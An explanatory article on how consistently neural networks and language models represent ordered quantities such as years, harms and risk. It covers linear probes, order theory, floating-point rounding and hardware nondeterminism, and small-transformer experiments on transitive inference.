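# Consistency of learned representations of ordered quantities such as risk or time

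## What a consistent order is and how it is read from a network

Dates, sums of money, degrees of harm and levels of risk all have an order, and a system that reasons about them has to keep that order consistent. Suppose a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, ranks an injury as more severe than a delay, and a death as more severe than an injury. To be consistent, it must also rank a death as more severe than a delay. Whether it does is an open empirical question, because training rewards good predictions and doesn't force the model's comparisons to agree with one another.

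Researchers can read a model's order from what it writes or from the numbers it computes along the way. Using the numbers seems more direct, but it needs some care because a very common method returns a consistent ranking no matter what the network has learned.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer combines a token's list with information from the tokens before it and produces a new list of the same length. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one token. In Meta's Llama-2 models, activations range from 4,096 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest.

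An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and it is also described by a list of numbers. Projecting an activation on a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the activation's score. With three entries instead of thousands, the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (1, 0, 2) give a score of 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. Strict geometry would also divide by the direction's length, but this doesn't change how activations rank.

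Most directions don't correspond to any particular property, so to find one that tracks the year, researchers train a linear probe, a small model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through a Llama-2 model and saved the activation on its last token at each layer. They then used ridge regression to choose one weight for each entry of the activation. This method minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual death years, plus a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The weights are the direction, and an activation's score along it, plus a constant, is an estimate of the year.

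Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on names not used to fit it. The network stays frozen throughout. Accurate predictions on these new names mean that the year can be read from the network's activations. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses the year. *Probes and Validity*, an online note on the method, explains this distinction.

### Total, weak, partial and cyclic orders

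Years form a total order because, of any two different years, one is always later. People sorted by year of death form a weak order, since several of them may share a year. Patients whom a hospital sorts into five grades of severity also form a weak order. Everyone in grade 4 ranks above everyone in grade 3, and patients in the same grade are tied. Three items can be ranked in six ways without ties, or thirteen ways if ties are allowed.

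*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions for a weak order, using moral wrongness as the example. Completeness means that for any two items, a judge can say which is worse or that they are equally wrong. Transitivity means that if x is at least as wrong as y, and y at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z. When a finite list of items meets both conditions, one can assign each item a number so that the larger number always marks the worse item.

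Some harms may not be comparable. Consider a broken arm, a broken arm with a cut hand, and the loss of a year's savings. The broken arm with the cut is worse than the broken arm alone, but a reasonable judge might be unable to compare the loss of savings with either injury. These comparisons can't both be ties, because then the two injuries would also tie with each other. An order with such gaps is called a partial order. Any partial order can be extended to a total order by filling in the missing comparisons. Using a single score fills them in without showing which ones were missing, so the result includes comparisons between the savings and the injuries that the judge never made.

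Months have a cyclic order, because December comes both before and after January and the choice of first month is arbitrary. A network that learned a straight line for the months would therefore be slightly wrong. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, in which size adjectives from *tiny* to *gigantic* lay closest to a line, while the months did not fit a line well.

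A cycle among harms differs from the circle of the months. If A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits. Decision theorists object to such cycles with the money pump argument. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades, each attractive on its own, and end up with the option they started with and less money.

### Order, spacing and two statistics

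Numbers carry more structure than a ranking does, so it is easy to read too much into them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is harmless. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, graded from 1 to 10. Squaring all ten grades would lose nothing, since the size of the gap between grades 5 and 6 never had a meaning. On an interval scale, one may only multiply by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or one calendar to another. The gaps on an interval scale are meaningful, so we can use calendar years to say that the 1950s lasted as long as the 1990s.

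Harms can be ranked, but the scale is only ordinal until someone can establish that two steps in harm are equal. A probe for harm returns decimal scores regardless. If it scores a theft 3.5 and an assault 7.0, the ranking may be informative, but the scores don't justify concluding that the assault is twice as bad.

An internal representation of a quantity does not have to preserve its spacing, even when the quantity itself has an interval scale. For example, the Weber–Fechner law, from nineteenth-century research on the senses, holds that perceived magnitude grows with the logarithm of the physical quantity, so the step from 10 to 20 feels as large as the step from 100 to 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Fechner derived the law by assuming that all just noticeable differences are equal steps of sensation.

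Papers on probes mostly report two statistics, R² and Spearman rank correlation. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions whose total squared error is the same as the average's. Spearman correlation replaces the predictions and the true values with their ranks, then measures how closely the ranks agree, from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for the same order. It therefore doesn't depend on the spacing between values. For example, if the true quantities are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a direction scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman correlation is 1, but R² is only about 0.68 even when the scores are stretched and shifted to fit as well as possible.

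R² also doesn't measure whether errors reverse the order of neighbouring items. If a probe predicts years of death spread evenly over 3,000 years with a typical error of 20 years, its R² exceeds 0.999. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probe puts two people who died five years apart in the wrong order about 43% of the time. Spearman's rank correlation is hardly more sensitive to such reversals. If ten items start in the right order and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every item is out of place, yet the correlation is still 0.94. Stevens also objected that rank correlation implicitly treats the steps between successive ranks as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify.

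The difference between Spearman correlation and R² can be informative. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the few directions along which the activations vary most. As they added more directions, Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They took this as further evidence that the model represents time and place, and that the probe's extra parameters help convert that representation into literal dates and coordinates.

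### Four requirements

"Consistent" covers several properties that can fail independently of one another:

- Transitivity: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- Monotonicity: the internal score never falls when the true quantity rises. A test of this needs a truth to compare with. The calendar supplies one for years. For harm an experimenter has to build one, for instance by describing a chemical spill of one litre, then ten, then a hundred.
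- Stability: the same order appears whatever the wording, the format, the language or the order of presentation.
- Agreement: the order in the activations matches the order in the model's answers.

A probe that picked up the length of a description would rank harms transitively but wrongly, so it would fail on monotonicity. It would also fail on stability, because rewording the descriptions would change the ranking. A model's answers can be unstable too. Wasson and colleagues showed five language models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, using six sets of violations at different levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing which violation came first changed the resulting ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one.

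### Why a single score can never show a cycle

Transitivity is the only one of the four requirements that the method of measurement can guarantee. Let s be any rule that gives each item one number, and rank A above B whenever s(A) > s(B). If s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), then s(A) > s(C), so the ranking is transitive. Any two numbers can also be compared, and equal numbers give ties, so the ranking is always a weak order.

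This proof doesn't depend on the network. It holds for any rule that gives each item one number, including a linear or nonlinear probe, a probe that points in a random direction, a probe on an untrained network, or a lottery draw. Rounding can create a tie or even misplace an item, but it cannot create a cycle, because each item still has one fixed number. So if a researcher fits one probe, scores each harm once and sorts the harms by score, the lack of cycles in the ranking follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about the network.

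A pointwise probe scores each item separately, and sorting items by those scores cannot produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares pointwise methods with pairwise ones, which look at two items at a time, and warns that neither kind of objective guarantees transitivity. This warning applies to the training objective, which is not computed over the whole list at once, rather than to the order obtained by sorting the scores.

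The converse also holds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, some score reproduces a set of pairwise preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. The paper considers majority preferences among people who rate a model's answers, but the reasoning applies to any set of pairwise choices. If there are no cycles, we can start from any item and keep moving to one that beats it without ever returning to an earlier item, so on a finite list we must eventually reach an item that nothing beats. That item gets the highest score, and we repeat the process on the remaining items to assign the lower scores.

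Liu and colleagues also show that any cycle, however long, contains a cycle of three, so a test only has to check triples. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

### Where an inconsistency can appear

An inconsistency can arise only where the proof's assumption of one fixed number per item fails. This can happen between readouts, when two probes, two layers, or a probe and the model's answers give different rankings. Each ranking is transitive by itself, but if three probes vote on every pair, the majority can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. It can also happen between contexts, because a layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the same harm may score differently in a prompt about hospitals than in one about insurance. Finally, it can happen when the network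 processes two items together and outputs a comparison.

An invented example with four harms shows the difference. The table gives each harm's score from a single probe, then its rank on each of three features, where 1 is the worst.

| Harm | Probe score | Pain | Money lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 9.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken wrist | 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mugging | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
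| Leaked medical record | 2.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Sorting by the probe score gives the order death, wrist, mugging, leak. All six pairs and four triples are consistent, because sorting by a single score always gives a consistent order.

Now suppose a model compares the harms two at a time and calls one worse if it is worse on at least two of the three features. It calls death worse than every other harm. The wrist comes out worse than the mugging because of pain and duration, and the mugging worse than the leak because of pain and money. But the leak comes out worse than the wrist because of money and duration. No score can match these last three judgments, because the wrist would have to score higher than the mugging, the mugging higher than the leak, and the leak higher than the wrist. Yet the rule does not look perverse. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision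 Problems* (2026) traces the "best two out of three" pattern to May, who observed in 1954 that preferences based on several features are often nontransitive.

The cycle is also easy to miss. Three of the four triples include death and contain no cycle, and a test that checked only which harm was ranked worst would not detect the problem. Adding up the places would also hide the cycle, because the wrist, the mugging and the leak each total 9 and would tie. So would a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score and derives every choice probability from the difference between two scores. If each of the three harms beat the next by the same margin, the model would give them equal scores and predict a 50% chance of either choice in each pair.

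Scores also constrain the size of the margins. If every margin is a difference between two scores, then the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The margins around any cycle therefore add up to zero. The three margins in the cycle above are all positive, so they cannot add up to zero.

A probe can detect such a cycle only if it lets the two items interact, and giving it both activations is not enough. Suppose the network processes A and B in separate prompts, and a linear probe adds a weighted sum of A's activation to a weighted sum of B's. Averaging its comparisons over both orders of presentation leaves the difference between one score for A and one for B, which again gives a transitive order. The interaction can come from the network if one prompt contains both items and the probe reads the resulting activation. Stoehr and colleagues do this with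 prompts about whether one item exceeds another on some criterion. This requires many more runs of the model, since a list of eight items has 28 pairs.

The scoring formula can also produce interaction. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a preference model whose score for a pair changes sign when the two items are swapped. In two dimensions, the simplest such score for A at (a₁, a₂) and B at (b₁, b₂) is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the wrist, the mugging and the leak are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, each beats the next around the circle by about 0.87.

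## Theory: continuous orders and finite digital numbers

The method for scoring a list of harms without cycles starts with the worst item, but an infinite collection may not have a worst item. In mathematics, the risks between 0 and 1 are an infinite collection, and so are moments in time. A computer, however, stores every quantity as one of finitely many numbers. Some orders that no score can represent on a continuous domain are easy to represent on a finite one, but using finitely many numbers also introduces errors.

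### Density and completeness

An order is dense if there is a third item between any two different items. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are dense because the average of two different fractions is a fraction between them.

Completeness here means that an order has no gaps, which is unrelated to the completeness of a judge who can compare any two items. In Richard Dedekind's 1872 version, an order is complete if, however one cuts it into a lower and an upper part, exactly one number marks the cut, either the largest in the lower part or the smallest in the upper part. The rationals fail this test when the upper part contains every positive fraction whose square exceeds 2 and the lower part contains all other fractions. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, and fractions come as close to √2 as one likes from either side, so no fraction marks the cut. The real numbers include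 √2 and fill every other gap of this kind, which makes them complete as well as dense.

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so neighbouring numbers have nothing between them. A cut between two neighbours therefore has two markers, the number just below it and the number just above, whereas each cut in a continuous order has exactly one. Many textbooks instead define completeness by requiring every non-empty set with an upper bound to have a least upper bound. A finite list meets this definition because every non-empty subset has a largest member, even though the list consists of separate steps.

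### When real numbers can represent an order

The steps between digital numbers are not a problem for an order with only finitely many levels. Five grades of severity, for example, need only five numbers. More generally, real numbers can represent any weak order, which may include ties, on a countable collection. A collection is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.

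To prove this, we list the items as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. An item's score is the sum of ½ if x₁ ranks below it, ¼ if x₂ does, ⅛ if x₃ does, and so on. If A ranks above B, everything below B is also below A, and B itself adds to A's score but not to its own, so A scores higher. Tied items have the same items below them, so they get the same score.

The real numbers are not countable, as Georg Cantor proved, so this argument doesn't cover every order on a continuous domain. On such a domain, a score exists exactly when the order has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set D such that, whenever A ranks above B, some member of D ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. For the real line, the rationals are such a set. The proof reuses the sum above but adds terms only for members of D, one for each member below the item and another for each member below or tied with it. The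 theorem grew out of Cantor's 1895 work on the order of the rationals. Garrett Birkhoff gave a general version in his book *Lattice Theory*, and Gérard Debreu brought it into economics in 1954.

One function is usually not enough to represent an order in which some items are incomparable. Hack (2024), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, studies how well one or several real-valued functions can capture such an order. One of the thesis's main cases is ranking probability distributions by uncertainty. Researchers usually replace this ranking with a single number, Shannon entropy, but Hack argues that this is imperfect because one function can't in general represent the underlying relation faithfully.

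### One death against any number of delays

An order can be defined for every pair of items and still be impossible to represent with a single real-valued score. The standard example is the lexicographic order. If each outcome is described by two real numbers, the probability of a death and the length of a delay, this order ranks outcomes by the probability of a death and uses the delay only to break ties.

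Suppose a score s represented this order. For each probability p, the outcome (p, 1) is worse than (p, 0), so s(p, 1) is larger than s(p, 0), and some rational number q(p) lies between them. For any higher probability p′, the outcome (p′, 0) is worse than (p, 1), so s(p′, 0) is larger than s(p, 1), and q(p′) is larger than q(p). Every real probability would then have its own rational number. But there are uncountably many real probabilities and only countably many rationals, so no such score exists.

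The rule "any death outweighs any number of delays" resembles this order, but a score can represent it because deaths come in whole numbers. With d deaths and t delays, the score d + t/(1 + t) works because the second term is always below 1. A million delays and no deaths score about 0.999999, and one death scores 1. This score also works if t is a continuous length of delay. The impossibility proof applies when the more important quantity varies continuously, as in "any increase in the probability of death, however small, outweighs any delay". If the domain is finite, a score exists for that rule too. For example, with at most 999,999 delays, the score 1,000,000d + t works for whole deaths, and it works for a finite list of probabilities if d is replaced by the rank of each probability.

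The theorem therefore can't explain why a network trades some deaths for enough delays, because the network handles only finitely many numbers. Those numbers must still be precise enough to distinguish all the levels the rule needs, which is a real constraint in practice.

### Floating-point numbers

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which are a binary form of scientific notation. Each has a sign, a significand (the leading digits) and an exponent that sets the power of two. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the significand. The first binary digit of an ordinary significand is always 1 and is not stored, so the format has 8 significant binary digits. It can represent 65,279 different finite values.

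These values are not evenly spaced. Between 1 and 2 they are 1/128 apart, and the spacing doubles at every power of two. Between 1024 and 2048 it is 8, so the nearest available numbers around the present are 1992, 2000, 2008 and so on. The years 2001 and 2003 both become 2000. The standard rule sends a number halfway between two neighbours to the one whose last binary digit is 0, and as a result all nine years from 1996 to 2004 become 2000. Formats with longer significands keep these years apart:

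| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Spacing from 1024 to 2048 | 2001 and 2003 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2000 and 2000 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2001 and 2003 |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 1/8192 | 2001 and 2003 |

Read as years, the spacing of float32 in this range is about an hour.

Because the spacing is uneven, it matters whether a risk is written as the probability of failure or of safe operation. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is 0.99609375, and everything from about 0.998 up to 1 rounds to 1. Two plants that run safely with probabilities 0.999 and 0.9999 would therefore both get a 1, although the first is ten times as likely to fail. Their probabilities of failure, 0.001 and 0.0001, remain clearly distinct because bfloat16 numbers are much closer together near zero.

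The score for deaths and delays has the same limit. With no deaths and 511 delays, d + t/(1 + t) equals 511/512, which rounds to 1 in bfloat16. So 511 or more delays score the same as one death. They never score higher, but the rule no longer holds strictly.

### Why a vector can keep the years apart

A language model receives the year as tokens and represents it in an activation with thousands of entries, not as one bfloat16 number. The network can spread the information over these entries. Two are enough if one holds 2000 and the other holds the remainder, so that 2001 becomes (2000, 1) and 2003 becomes (2000, 3). Bfloat16 stores all of these numbers exactly.

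Entries can separate nearby years without having such distinct roles. Suppose eight entries hold the year plus 0, 1, 2 and so on to 7, each rounded to bfloat16. For 2001, four entries round to 2000 and four to 2008, so their average is 2004. For 2003, two round to 2000 and six to 2008, so their average is 2006. No single entry stores either year correctly, but the averages differ by exactly two years. Both averages are three years too high, which doesn't affect the ranking.

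However, a probe's score is again a single number. If that number is around 2000 and the researcher rounds it to bfloat16, many neighbouring years get the same score. The averages 2004 and 2006 round to different values, 2000 and 2008, but the years 2003 and 2004, whose averages are 2006 and 2007, both round to 2008. Computing the projection in float32 avoids this, and so does subtracting the average year first, since bfloat16 can represent every whole number from −256 to 256.

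### Rounding creates ties, and summation can create reversals

Rounding a finished score to the nearest machine number can create a tie between two items, but it can't reverse their order. Suppose x is smaller than y, but x rounds to a and y rounds to a smaller number, b. Since x is at least as close to a as to b, it lies at or above their midpoint. By the same reasoning, y lies at or below the midpoint. This contradicts the assumption that x is smaller than y, so rounding is monotone.

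Ties can be common in low-precision scores. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied models that score documents by relevance to a search query. When a small model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, scored 100 documents in bfloat16, they received only about 81 different scores on average, compared with almost 100 in float32. This model turns its output into a probability, and many probabilities fall just below 1, where bfloat16 has few values. For one query, more than a dozen documents shared the score 0.99609375. The Spearman correlation between the bfloat16 and float32 rankings was still 0.999.

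Ties can also make a result look better than it is. Sorting programs often leave tied items in their original order, and some datasets list the relevant documents first. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this gave the reranker a higher quality score in bfloat16 than in float32. It also made the reranker look better than a competitor that scored higher once they had accounted for the ties. The same could happen in a study of harms if the researcher enters them from mild to severe, because every tied pair would then stay in the correct order.

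A reversal needs more than one rounding. A probe's score is a sum of thousands of products, and the computer may round at each addition. The result then depends on the sequence of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is large enough to push the total up to the next available number, 1.0078. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number rounds away separately and the total stays at 1. Comparing those terms with a second, invented set gives a reversal:

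| Item and its terms | Exact sum | Added left to right | Added right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.0016, 0.0027, 1 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| B: 1, 0.0030, 0.0030 | 1.0060 | 1 | 1.0078 |

B should rank above A. Adding right to left gives this ranking, and adding left to right reverses it. Processors usually keep running sums at higher precision than bfloat16 and round afterwards, so the effect within one sum is smaller than in this example. Still, adding in a different sequence can change which way the result rounds, and later layers then work with different numbers.

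Later operations can also magnify the error. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the expression (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 for any nonzero δ. In bfloat16 with δ = 1/512, the sum 1 + δ rounds to 1, subtracting 1 leaves 0, and multiplying by 512 still gives 0. An item with a true score of 1 would then rank below an item with a score of 0.5.

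In practice, users don't control the sequence of addition, which depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many prompts they process together. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 combinations of these settings, always taking the most probable next token. One run gave the token *know* a probability of 49.75% and *have* 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave *have* 46.65% and *know* 46.64%, so it continued with a different word.

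A test for cycles that compares saved scores can't find one. If the test instead reruns the network for each comparison, an item may get a slightly different score each time. Three nearly tied items could then form a cycle that reflects these small differences rather than what the network has learned.

### Values that compare with nothing

Floating-point formats also include positive and negative infinity and a value called NaN, for "not a number". A result too large for the format becomes infinite. The limit is about 65,500 in float16 and about 3 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and so does dividing zero by zero. Any addition or multiplication involving NaN also gives NaN, so a single NaN entry in an activation makes the whole projection NaN.

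NaN is not less than, greater than or equal to any number, including itself, so it is an exception to the rule that scoring each item once produces a weak order. Treating it as tied with everything doesn't help, because it would tie with both 1 and 3, even though 3 is greater than 1. NaN can also disturb the ranking of ordinary items. Python's built-in sort, for example, leaves the list 3, NaN, 1 unchanged because it never compares 3 with 1 directly. Checking for NaN before sorting avoids these problems.

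### Rounding and just-noticeable differences

Ties that come from rounding are transitive. If A and B round to the same number, and B and C do too, then all three share that number. Ties in human perception may not be transitive. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), R. Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before, running from one cube to five. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, but may clearly prefer the first to the last.

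Luce called an order of this kind a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a score, and A ranks above B only if A's score exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold, the just-noticeable difference. For example, with a threshold of three years, 2001 is indistinguishable from 2003, and 2003 from 2005, but 2005 is noticeably later than 2001. By contrast, bfloat16 rounds 2001 and 2003 to 2000 and 2005 to 2008, so it merges 2001 with 2003 but separates 2003 from 2005, although both pairs are two years apart.

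A model that is allowed to answer "equally bad" could plausibly do so whenever two outcomes differ by less than some threshold. Its ties would then not be transitive, although its strict judgements would contain no cycle, and a test that required a weak order would count this as a contradiction. Researchers can also create a semiorder themselves if they treat every score gap below some margin as undecided because a different processor might have reversed it. The margin is a threshold, so the resulting ties are not transitive, even though the stored scores form a weak order.

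### What floating-point networks can represent

The classical universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They assume exact real arithmetic, so they don't show whether rounding limits what a network can approximate. In 2024, Park and colleagues extended the result to floating-point arithmetic for two simple activation functions, the nonlinear functions a network applies between its weighted sums.

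More general theorems followed in 2025. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Hwang, Park and colleagues identified a necessary condition: the first layer must be able to produce different outputs for different inputs. If two inputs give identical first-layer outputs whatever the weights, later layers cannot separate them because they receive the same numbers in both cases. They also proved that this condition is sufficient, given mild requirements on the activation function. Common activation functions such as sigmoid, ReLU and GELU meet the condition over nearly the whole range of floating-point numbers.

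Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks can exactly match any target function after its values are rounded to machine numbers. This holds even if the activation function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, however many layers it has. But floating-point rounding is slightly nonlinear, and their construction uses this to match any rounded target.

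These proofs assumed that the computer adds from left to right, which real processors don't always do. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption. They showed that four layers are enough for any fixed order of addition, even if the activation function has small errors. They also give examples that fail the first-layer condition. If the activation function is the cosine, no network that must also handle moderately large inputs can separate 0 from the smallest positive machine number. Roughly speaking, if the network adds a large constant to the two inputs, rounding removes the difference between them. If the constant is small, both sums are so close to 0 that their cosines round to 1.

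The theorems mean that finite precision alone doesn't prevent a network from distinguishing two different inputs. They don show that training will find the right order. A network that can represent every function can also represent every wrong ranking, and if it compares harms in pairs, it can represent every cycle, such as A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The theorems cover plain feedforward networks with as many units as the construction needs, whereas a language model has a fixed size and also uses attention. They also concern inputs that already differ as machine numbers. If 2001 and 2003 are each given to a network as a single bfloat16 number, both are rounded to 2000 before the first layer, and no network can recover the difference.

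### Rounding against learned error

Measurements suggest that learned error usually causes more misordering than rounding does. Results from Yang and colleagues allow a fairly direct comparison, using a measure of ranking quality that reaches 100 when the relevant documents come first. On English Wikipedia passages, the reranker scored 73.5 in float32, more than 26 points short with almost no rounding error, though faulty labels may explain some of the shortfall. Running the network in bfloat16 but converting to float32 for the last scoring step gave 73.4. Doing the last step in bfloat16 as well gave 68.4, averaged over all ways of breaking the ties. Almost all the damage from rounding therefore came from the last step, which takes little extra compute to run in float32.

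Similarly, if a probe estimates years with a typical error of 20 years, storing its final estimate in bfloat16 adds at most 4 years of error for any date between 1024 and 2048.

Rounding matters more when two options are nearly tied. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on three types of graphics processor and measured the gap between the two most probable tokens in nats, where a gap of g means the first token is e^g times as probable as the second. The median gap was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so most choices were not close to a tie. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats.

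Changing the processor moved the gap by a median of 0.063 nats in bfloat16. At the first token where two runs differed, the median gap was 0.125 nats, or about 53% against 47% if there are only two options. The gap between *know* and *have* in the first of the two runs above was also about 0.125. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so such flips may come from a single rounding step in the tokens' scores. With float32 arithmetic, the shift fell to a few hundred-thousandths of a nat. Cooper and colleagues found no precision at which flips stop altogether, because reducing the noise tenfold only makes flips about ten times rarer.

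By a rough estimate from these figures, changing the processor would flip 0.2% to 0.5% of single-token choices in bfloat16. The rate would be higher in a test built from closely matched harms, because such a test contains more near-ties than ordinary text. Divergence also becomes more likely the longer the model writes before it answers. At 0.2% per token, a 1,000-token response has about an 86% chance of diverging somewhere, and everything after that point may differ. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 hardware settings was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

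Rounding is unlikely to explain a wrong order when the judgement is one word with a clear margin. It is a plausible explanation when the judgement is close and follows long reasoning, which can be checked by repeating the test in float32. Differences between runs can also have causes other than arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different prompts. Before they held the date constant, this alone produced differences of up to 37.6% that looked like a hardware effect.

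## Controlled experiments: orders taught in training or in the prompt

A network has the capacity to represent an order, but it may not learn one in training. It is also hard to know what a language model was taught, since its training text may already contain any comparison a researcher thinks of. Researchers therefore invent an order, teach a network some of the comparisons, and check whether its answers to the withheld comparisons fit the same order.

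### Transitive inference and the distance effect

Psychologists call this task transitive inference. In 1971, Bryant and Trabasso taught children how neighbouring items in a series compared, then asked them about pairs farther apart. Squirrel monkeys that had learned the neighbouring pairs of a five-item list did about as well on new pairs as four-year-old children, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, and at least 20 species have shown some form of the ability.

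A learner could solve the task by chaining, using A > B, B > C and C > D to work out that A > D. Longer chains leave more room for error, so distant pairs should be harder. Alternatively, the learner could place the items along a line and compare their positions, which should make distant pairs easier. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* sets out these two predictions and reports that accuracy generally rises with distance, a pattern psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

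Pairs that include an end item are weaker evidence of a learned order. A learner can answer A against D just by remembering that A, the top item, wins every comparison. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* explains that the crucial pair in a five-item list is B against D, because training rewards B and D equally often.

### A hidden order learned from neighbours

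Nishit Singh gave this task to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (June 2026). Each network had one layer and roughly 50,000 parameters, and each item was a single meaningless token. For a list of 15 items, the network trained only on the 14 neighbouring pairs, in both orders, and learned to output whether the first item ranked below or above the second. Singh then tested it on the other 91 pairs. Other runs used lists of 10 and 20 items.

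The networks learned the training pairs almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, along with a change in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network stores for each token before any layer processes it. Singh tracked this change on the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. An item's position along this direction was essentially unrelated to its rank at the start of training, but the correlation between them was 0.96 for 15 items at the best point in training.

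The networks also showed the distance effect. Singh measured confidence as the difference between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. Confidence grew with the distance between the items in the order, even when accuracy was at its maximum. The items' separation on the principal component also grew with that distance.

These figures are a best case, because Singh reports every result at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on distant pairs, which are also the test pairs. With further training, that accuracy fell and the embeddings became less linear. Twenty-five of the 91 distant pairs include the top or bottom item, and a network could get those right by memorising the ends. The network also processes both items together, so even with high accuracy its answers could in principle contain cycles, unless it gets every pair right.

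### Why the smallest embeddings form a line

Singh attributes the line to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training. Networks trained without it never organised their embeddings this way.

Suppose there are N items, numbered from 0 to N − 1. Item i has the embedding hᵢ, and the network computes its score sᵢ by projecting hᵢ on a fixed direction w of length 1. Training asks each item to outscore the one below it by at least a margin γ:

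sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Many sets of embeddings satisfy this. Singh assumes that weight decay selects the set with the smallest total squared length.

The squared length of hᵢ equals sᵢ² plus the squared length of the part of hᵢ perpendicular to w, by Pythagoras's theorem. The perpendicular part does not affect the scores, so it is zero in the smallest solution. All the embeddings then lie on the line through the origin in the direction of w.

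It remains to find the scores with the smallest sum of squares. Singh shows that if any gap is wider than γ, narrowing it reduces the sum. A shorter proof uses an identity in which m is the average score and the sum on the right runs over all pairs with i < j:

Σ sᵢ² = N·m² + (1/N) · Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ)²

Between items i and j there are j − i gaps of at least γ each, so sⱼ − sᵢ is at least (j − i)γ. Every squared difference is therefore smallest when all the gaps equal γ. The first term is smallest when m is 0. Both conditions can hold together, and they give exactly one solution:

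sᵢ = γ · (i − (N − 1)/2)

With four items and a margin of 1, the scores are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

The result describes the best solution under these assumptions, not how a network changes during training. It therefore doesn't explain why the networks later moved away from the line, and Singh leaves that question open.

### Why the ends stretch

The embeddings in Singh's experiment were unevenly spaced. The middle items lay close together, and the two end items extended beyond the straight trend. Singh attributes this to the number of comparisons each item appears in. A middle item has two neighbours and an end item has one, so the end item could supposedly drift outward with a smaller penalty.

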